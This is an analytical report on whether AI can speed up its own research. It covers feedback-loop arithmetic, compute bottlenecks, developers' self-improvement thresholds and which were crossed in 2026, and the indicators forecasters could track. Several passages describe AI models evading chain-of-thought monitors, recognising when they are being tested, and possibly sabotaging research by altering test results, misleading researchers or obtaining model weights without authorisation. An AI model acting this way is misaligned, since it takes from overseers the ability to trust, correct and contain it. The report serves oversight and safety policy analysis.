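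An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If uplift rose from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the recent gain would be 19 per cent (2^(1/4) = 1.19), which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

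A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. If its strength is 0.5, each gain produces a further gain half as large, and together they add up to twice the original gain. A company whose staff and chips keep growing at the same rate would eventually progress twice as fast as it would without the loop. At a strength of 0.8, it would progress five times as fast, but it would still slow down if it stopped adding people and chips.

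METR's findings at Anthropic fit a loop of this kind. If AI makes progress there 1.61 times as fast as it would be without AI, the formula gives a strength of 1 − 1/1.61, or about 0.4. The true strength could be higher, because Anthropic's pace may not yet reflect its latest models. Nobody has observed how fast progress would be with a fixed stock of chips. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a commentary by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on compute, which they think is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If they are right, that is a strong argument against a self-sustaining loop at Anthropic, but AI could still be contributing to progress.

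### Would research run out of experiment compute?

So far the model has treated research effort as labour. But a company with a fixed stock of chips can't run more experiments just because it has more AI researchers. The researchers also run on chips, so adding more of them can leave fewer chips for experiments.

How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (how easily one can replace the other). Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula. With equal weights on compute (K) and labour (L), it is:

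output = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Keep K at 1 and raise L from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, the powers inside the brackets are both −1, and:

output = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98

If σ is 2, the powers are both ½, and:

output = (½ + ½ × 10)² = 30.25

The same hundredfold increase in labour produces either twice as much research or 30 times as much:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
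|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is above 1, AI labour can eventually replace most of the missing compute, and the loop still sustains itself when r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight. This threshold is 2 with equal weights. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, it is 1.8, which is close to the highest of Ho and Whitfill's estimates.

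If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Acceleration could then continue indefinitely only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. But the ceiling might be high. At σ = 0.8, unlimited labour would allow 16 times as much research.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make a compute bottleneck unlikely.

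They then allowed for the growing size of the best models. A realistic test of a new idea needs a model close in size to the leading ones, so useful experiments can become more expensive even as chips get cheaper. When they counted near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their mathematical model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

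The second version is closer to how AI research works, but its data are worse. Both versions rely on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assume that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The two figures differ greatly, though they may define training differently. A fixed ratio also assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

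The first estimate isn't reliable either. Measuring compute prices another way lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1. Neither result is good evidence for or against a compute bottleneck.

Training compute may matter as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that some improvements in language-model design are worth much more at larger scale. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a stricter level, which takes more compute.

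This weakens the case for a software-only explosion in two ways. If some software improvements help only because companies keep building larger models, progress would slow once companies could no longer get more chips. Past growth in compute may also have made software research look more productive than it was, in which case r is lower than estimated. However, not every improvement depends on larger models. The choice between two common optimisers, for example, made about the same difference at every size that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

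One reply to the compute objection is that researchers can often predict from small experiments how a large one will turn out. If a trial at a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the same chips allow a thousand times as many trials. This makes research faster, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small trials.

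AI could also choose better experiments, design them more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. This is the strongest reply, because there is no known limit to how good research taste can get. Better taste may still have practical limits, because if even a perfectly chosen idea needs one large test, the number of large tests that can be run still restricts progress.

More efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment on a model of fixed ability. But if the leading model improves at the same rate, researchers need a correspondingly better model for a realistic test, so the number of near-frontier experiments they can run stays the same.

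Finally, companies' total stock of chips has been growing by about 3.3 times a year, and METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months. This is a good reason to expect continued acceleration in the short term, but it doesn't show that software alone could sustain the loop.

A company could resolve much of this disagreement by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute and measuring their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper method, asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone helped almost as much as doubling both, a compute bottleneck would look unlikely in the near future.

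### Loops that already work

AI already improves the systems it runs on, but the known examples have small or slow effects. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, making the next Gemini model slightly cheaper to train. If software efficiency triples every year, ordinary research produces a gain of that size in about three days.

The feedback loop might also run out of improvements to make. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making low-level code faster, and this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends by itself. If code already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed, research can make it at most twice as fast. If that code accounts for half of the total computing cost, doubling its speed cuts the total by only a quarter. For acceleration to continue, AI would also have to improve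 the parts that are harder to check, such as the design of the model.

Data could become another limit. Some researchers think most algorithmic progress really comes from better training data, and filtering out bad text may give only a one-off benefit. AI can help build new training environments, so this limit may be easier to overcome than a shortage of chips, but it isn't clear how much that can help.

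A feedback loop that produced better chips would remove one of these limits. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had helped design Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models. The models' changes reduced the area of the basic circuits by about 13 per cent in one unit and 10 per cent in another. One redesigned multiplier was about 15 per cent smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI confirmed the changes on the manufactured chip.

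OpenAI's models also worked on circuits that engineers had already optimised heavily. On an AMD graphics chip, they improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 per cent. OpenAI describes this as "roughly a year of progress" in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

These are real improvements to commercial products, but their effect on AI progress is much smaller than the percentages suggest. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips*, a German report, points out that the savings apply to individual circuit blocks, not to the whole chip, and that AMD's 14 per cent doesn't mean a graphics chip is 14 per cent faster. The estimate of a year's progress comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the result.

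Models are getting better at chip design. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果*, a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra at speeding up a small open-source processor with a similar budget. All five models OpenAI tested did even better when they designed a processor from written requirements, but they could leave out features of the original that did little for speed. OpenAI therefore wants a stricter test, closer to commercial chip design.

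The main limitation of this loop is how long each cycle takes. New software can reach a company's agents as soon as it passes its tests, while a new chip has to be manufactured, tested and installed before agents can use it for research. If the whole process takes three years, and AI cuts the design work from one year to five months, the total falls from 36 months to 29, so new chips arrive only 1.24 times as fast. AI would also have to speed up manufacturing and construction for this loop to run quickly.

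The loop through money is probably stronger. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, data and staff. This is already happening, and it could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not. But it depends on customers, investors, electricity and planning permission. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Governments and local communities can see and slow this loop much more easily than one that runs on chips a company already owns.

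## Where have developers set their thresholds, and which have been crossed?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for AI research ability at which they say they will take extra precautions. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had crossed one. OpenAI's announcement was about how useful a single model is to its researchers, while Anthropic's was about how fast its models are improving as a group, so the announcements don't show which company is further ahead.

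### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research, which is reached either with a superhuman research-scientist agent or when OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

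Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has one threshold for automated AI research, and there are two ways to meet that as well. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
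2. Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
3. Progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If compute and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain per year, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so Anthropic would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to double the rate of progress. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, their productivity would have to reach about 3.5 times its normal level.

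The first condition is also stricter than METR's comparison, which estimated that Anthropic's models have recently been improving 1.9 times as fast as in a period that METR warned may have been unusually slow. Suppose that Anthropic would expect its index to rise 14 points a year without AI, but that the index had once sustained a rise of 18 points a year. To meet the condition, the pace would have to reach 36 points a year, twice the 18, whereas 1.9 times 14 is about 27.

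Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets separate levels for the pace of AI progress and the automation of AI research. In the September 2025 version, AI reaches the first level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024. It reaches the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost.

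| Threshold | What it measures | Who decides | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | How much a model helps each researcher | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Full automation, or five times the 2024 pace | The same | Safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic | Replacement of all researchers, or twice the pace | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, with outside review of some risk reports |
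| Google DeepMind | Replacement of a research team, or about twice the pace | Internal governance bodies | A reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's two thresholds are far apart. A model that doubled or tripled the pace of AI progress could meet the other two companies' tests while OpenAI still rated it High, the same rating it would give a very good assistant.

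### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol lower

OpenAI announced on 17 November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not. A model meets this threshold if it helps as much as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI tested both models on debugging, writing fast low-level code and training small models. None of these tests measures that help, because none records how much more researchers get done with the model. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether each model met the threshold from its scores and from the company's experience of using it.

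A general capability score would not have separated the two models. Mowshowitz notes that they are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although several other tests show substantial differences. OpenAI also describes Astra as the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets the threshold, so an unreleased model could have met it earlier. That matters because this risk begins inside the company.

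OpenAI writes in its system card that a model this capable could corrupt research that later decisions rely on, for example by altering test results, generating unsuitable training data or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Such changes might look like ordinary work and do no immediate damage, but weaken the safety measures for future models. A research agent could also obtain credentials or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and run without authorisation.

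OpenAI then expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment during internal training and testing, and restricted access to more permissive versions of the model. It is hard to tell how much of this the High rating caused, because OpenAI had also rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and presents one set of safeguards for all its ratings.

In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz thinks the safeguards have some value but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage. Corrupted research is harder to catch because the action itself may look like normal work.

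### How Anthropic's position changed during 2026

Anthropic began the year with a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not. But it warned that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In its risk report that month, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field as "very low".

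In May, METR published original and updated versions of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's own tests were saturated, so its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. One of them hadn't answered a question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. More seriously, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field.

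The next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that Anthropic still considered the risk from automated research low, but with noticeably less conviction. By then Anthropic was also using leading indicators, as METR had recommended in May, and these pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI hadn't caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. It had no plans to release its internal Model 2, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it wasn't slowing development broadly. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.

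METR reviewed the August report with access to the private version. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The report's phrase "less than a factor of 2" was true, but gave readers little idea of how close to 2 the figure was. METR therefore thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, nevertheless leaned towards thinking that it hadn't.

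By October the case that the threshold had been crossed was stronger. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is read as a probability range, there was very roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true acceleration was already above two. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, said it looked as though the threshold "has already been crossed".

Anthropic disclosed its own decision in the documents for its stock-market listing, which Zinner compares. On 2 November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected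 from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The decision also looks reasonable on the public evidence, since a company that is already close to a twofold acceleration and sees no obvious bottleneck ahead can expect to reach twofold with only modest further progress. The weakest point is the baseline, because nobody outside Anthropic knows which earlier period it treated as its fastest.

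### Do the thresholds come too late?

A company can measure a model's capabilities only after doing the research that produced it, and it needs several models to establish a trend. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might therefore not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that such a delay had occurred in the past.

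OpenAI's pace test for Critical has a longer built-in delay, because progress has to run at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If OpenAI took three months to confirm this, it would by then have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 rate. The alternative test, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI recognised such an agent promptly.

Developers can act before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, and Anthropic relied on an expected doubling in November. OpenAI did something similar for cybersecurity in August, when it announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities, a day after reaching that conclusion. This flexibility makes the thresholds more useful as warnings, but it also makes the decisions harder to check.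 Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

A lower threshold would also give more warning, and Anthropic used to have one. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 policy, quotes a threshold that a model could meet by automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In March 2025, Anthropic made this a separate level below dramatic acceleration. The current policy no longer includes it, and the equivalent test is now the replacement of the entire research staff. Anthropic had a fair reason to be dissatisfied with the old test, which had come to depend on opinion. But the new one depends on private data and a disputed baseline, so it isn't clearly more objective. Anthropic says in the policy that it may make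 sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

### Who checks the developer's finding?

At all three companies, the company's own employees decide whether a model it wants to use has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the decision belongs to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

Anthropic's policy does include some checks. The company must show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches anonymously. The reports also go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Both must approve a report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review, but it hadn't done so for the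 August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

METR's reviews show how much outside scrutiny can add and how much it depends on the terms of access and publication. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. METR saw far more for its study of acceleration but had to publish its findings with heavy redactions.

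In the November review, METR found that the public report had understated the acceleration, which is good evidence against relying on a developer's own account. But this correction came 16 weeks after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released new models in the meantime.

Crossing the threshold is supposed to make outside review compulsory. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, at least one independent reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy and publish comments. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic can withhold material only for legal reasons. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold but said that its newest released model had not, so on a literal reading, the next risk report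 might not need outside review. Anthropic could easily settle this by saying that the requirement now applies.

The listing may have contributed more to disclosure than the safety policy did. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages two days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an otherwise hostile commentary, notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That gave Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate there, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary.

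### What does a crossing change?

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3, from February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to alone.

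The industry list is much more demanding. A developer would have to make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require Level 4 security on RAND's five-level scale. The developer would also have to show that its own staff, up to the chief executive, couldn't misuse the models, and that the models hadn't acquired dangerous goals. Its argument would have to allow for the possibility that AI systems had manipulated the evidence, because by then they might be doing much of the safety research.

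Anthropic's own plans are easier to meet, and it had started on them well before November:

- **Security research:** ambitious projects to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had launched these by April.
- **Monitoring:** records of all critical AI development work, which AI searches for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.
- **Alignment assessments:** systematic checks of how Claude behaves, including examination of the model's internal workings.
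- **Tests of safeguards:** an internal method that finds more ways around its safeguards than outsiders do in its bug-bounty programmes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this as complete on 6 October, after a comparison that covered its safeguards against biological weapons.

Crossing the threshold therefore requires Anthropic to do little that it wasn't already doing. After announcing the crossing, the company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". OpenAI has a stricter-sounding rule, that it must sufficiently minimise a risk before release, but it decides for itself what counts as sufficient.

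Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify which tests or protections will be needed. Both points have some force as objections to an automatic pause, but less as objections to saying in advance what will change when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic could have listed the decisions it would reconsider, such as how much research its agents may do without supervision, while remaining free to respond to competitors.

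At the end of November, Anthropic announced more concrete measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out principles for AI legislation and voluntary steps the company was taking towards them. It postponed the start of training for its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

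On 26 October, two weeks before it decided that the threshold was met, Anthropic told investors that it had already delayed training by more than a month, so the crossing didn't cause the postponement. The 14-day wait affects the feedback loop more directly, but only slightly. If Anthropic finished such a model every three months, capabilities researchers would be without the newest one about 15 per cent of the time, and they could still use the previous one.

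Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The second objection is more serious because much work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, could count as both. Amodei has asked Congress to go further than his own company has by making every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

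## What should forecasters track, and what do they expect?

Forecasters should track how quickly AI research is making models more efficient, and compare that with how quickly companies are adding people and chips. If efficiency gains speed up while companies keep adding people and chips at the same rate, AI is probably driving its own progress. No company publishes all the figures for this comparison, so forecasters have to rely on weaker indicators. Their forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2027 to the early 2030s.

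### Six indicators

A leading indicator changes before the pace of progress does, and a lagging one changes afterwards.

| Indicator | What it measures | Leads or lags | Main bias | Raises the odds of a self-sustaining loop | Lowers the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability tests | Success at set software and machine-learning tasks | Leads | Too optimistic, because the tasks have clear goals and automatic marking | Agents match experts at open-ended projects lasting weeks | Scores rise only on tasks that a computer can mark |
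| Task autonomy | Share of real research that AI leads or does alone | Leads, by less | Companies rate their own work, sometimes with their own models | AI chooses experiments well and people correct it less | The share stops rising while people still set every direction |
| Uplift | How many times more staff get done with AI | Leads slightly | Staff overestimate it | Each new model adds more than the last | Gains level off, or show up only in the amount of code |
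| Spending on AI labour against human labour | Cost of running research agents, divided by researchers' pay | Leads slightly | Includes wasted work, and changes with prices | It rises and more improvements reach new models | It rises and no more improvements reach new models |
| Algorithmic efficiency | How much less compute a given ability takes each year | Lags the research but leads the best models | Outsiders can't see unreleased methods | Gains speed up without faster growth in staff or chips | Gains stay the same despite far more AI labour |
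| Pace of progress | Yearly rise in model capability | Lags | Many causes can raise it | It keeps rising without faster growth in staff or chips | It falls back, or rises only when compute grows faster |

Ability tests give the earliest warning. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Charles Foster of METR calls one such benchmark an "early warning sign" because there is still a big gap between its tasks and real AI research. Some of this gap comes from how METR chooses tasks. Transformer's critique of the time horizon quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes the absence of other agents to work or compete with. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. A researcher with one chance to use an expensive chip cluster faces both difficulties.

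The tests are also least precise for the models that matter most. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take about 15 months to grow from 5 hours to 66, so forecasts that start from opposite ends of the interval would differ by that much.

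The simplest spending measure is the capital share, which is compute as a percentage of all research spending, but it can rise without AI taking over any of the researchers' work. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff, a capital share of 75 per cent. If it triples its compute spending just to run larger experiments, the share rises to 90 per cent. Comparing the cost of research agents with researchers' pay avoids this problem, but only the company knows how it divides its compute between agents and experiments.

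Todd suggests tracking the price of compute, which outsiders can see. If AI workers become much more valuable, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. The price of renting a given amount of compute has usually fallen by around 30 per cent a year, but it rose by 30 per cent in the four months before he wrote in spring 2026. Ordinary customers also rent chips, so a higher price could reflect the popularity of coding tools rather than faster AI research.

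Forecasters most want to know the pace of progress, but pace alone is weak evidence of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to grow 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who looked only at pace would have mistaken this for a feedback loop.

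### Faster staff or a stronger loop?

Suppose uplift at a company doubles in a year, from 1.5 to 3, and spending on agents grows from a tenth of researchers' pay to half. If its algorithms become three times as efficient and its models gain 15 points on a capability index, as they did the year before, then its staff are working faster but its progress hasn't sped up.

A shortage of experiment compute could cause this, or the extra work might not be very useful. New ideas might also have become harder to find just fast enough to cancel out the extra effort. In that last case AI is helping a lot, because progress would have slowed without it, but the loop isn't strong enough to speed progress up. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and compute may become a tighter limit as other limits ease. Both would tend to produce this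 pattern.

Now suppose uplift doubles in the same way, but the yearly efficiency gain rises from threefold to fivefold while headcount and experiment compute grow no faster than before. The company then gives its researchers the next model, uplift rises again, and the yearly gain reaches eightfold. This would mean the loop is strengthening. The second rise matters because one good discovery could explain the first, but would be unlikely to produce another as soon as a better model arrives.

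Even the second pattern wouldn't show that the loop could sustain itself, because the company is still adding people and chips. Self-sustaining acceleration requires r to be above 1, which means that progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding them.

### What could companies measure?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and recommends using them together, since none tracks automation perfectly. Several would be inexpensive to collect. A company already knows how many researchers it employs and what it spends on compute. It could also survey staff regularly and publish a list of what its agents may do without human approval. Software that records how researchers divide their time would be more informative, but it raises privacy concerns.

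Chan and colleagues also propose tracking whether people can still oversee the research, which the six indicators leave out. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by doing routine tasks, which gives people more time to review. They suggest tracking how often AI work has defects, broken down by how closely people checked it. They would be seriously concerned if that rate rose while a company was also using AI for more high-stakes decisions.

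They recommend measuring safety research separately from research that makes models more capable. Safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour. A single company-wide uplift figure would not show any such difference.

Chan and colleagues propose testing whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage research. METR's *Updates* describes two related exercises, in which outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents at Anthropic and then at OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities at both. However, tests of how models behave on their own may be getting less reliable. In a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, METR found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looks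 fake.

It is also unclear what reading on these measures would indicate excessive risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* raises this question and notes that Chan and colleagues don't set a clear limit. Any limit chosen now would be somewhat arbitrary. But companies could publish the figures before anyone agrees on a limit, and a few years of data would make it easier to choose one.

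### What do companies have to disclose?

In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no leading laboratory or hardware maker that systematically reported how much AI research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas improve new models. These figures would be among the most useful for forecasting because they would help separate AI's contribution from that of people and chips.

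METR's guide for laboratory staff summarises the main rules for developers of the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Such an assessment could discuss automated research, but the law doesn't require a company to publish the uplift its researchers get from AI or the pace of its progress.

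Companies publish most of the public evidence voluntarily, and they can stop when the results become awkward. When OpenAI released its data on research acceleration, one of its staff argued that recursive self-improvement will by default be visible only inside a few companies, and asked other AI companies to publish such data too. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that the public see only industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a single company accelerating much faster than the rest.

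### OpenAI's perplexity curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity on a text of N tokens is:

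log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the text before it)

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

OpenAI measures this on part of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier scores either, so forecasters can infer from the curve that new abilities are likely, but not which ones.

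Pachocki acknowledges that developers' scores are hard to compare because they train on different data and test on different text. A model that has seen more code will usually predict code better without being more capable in general. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. If one model divides a file into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.90 per token, its total is 900. If another divides the same file into 900 tokens and predicts it equally well, its total is also 900, but its score is 1.00 per token, which looks much worse. Scoring per character would fix this problem, but not the differences in training data.

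OpenAI's own models may have the same problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve doesn't correct for a change after GPT-4 in how OpenAI's models divide text. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after the first stage of training. On OpenAI's curve, GPT-5.2 is hardly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, although GPT-5.2 can do far more. Nearly all of that progress came from teaching models to reason and from other later training, so a forecaster who tracked only perplexity would have missed it.

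Pachocki's other two caveats are that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. No model can predict text perfectly, so progress will appear to slow as scores approach the limit, even though each small gain may bring a larger jump in ability.

The curve improves sharply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. He says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The improvement is therefore evidence of faster progress at OpenAI but weak evidence of a feedback loop.

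OpenAI also wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Under its proposal for shared standards, developers could pass the first limit only after showing that they can still monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief says laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. Other developers' figures weren't available when OpenAI published its own, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, says outsiders can't verify OpenAI's numbers. The curve would be far more useful if an independent group tested several companies' models on the same secret text.

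### What do forecasters expect?

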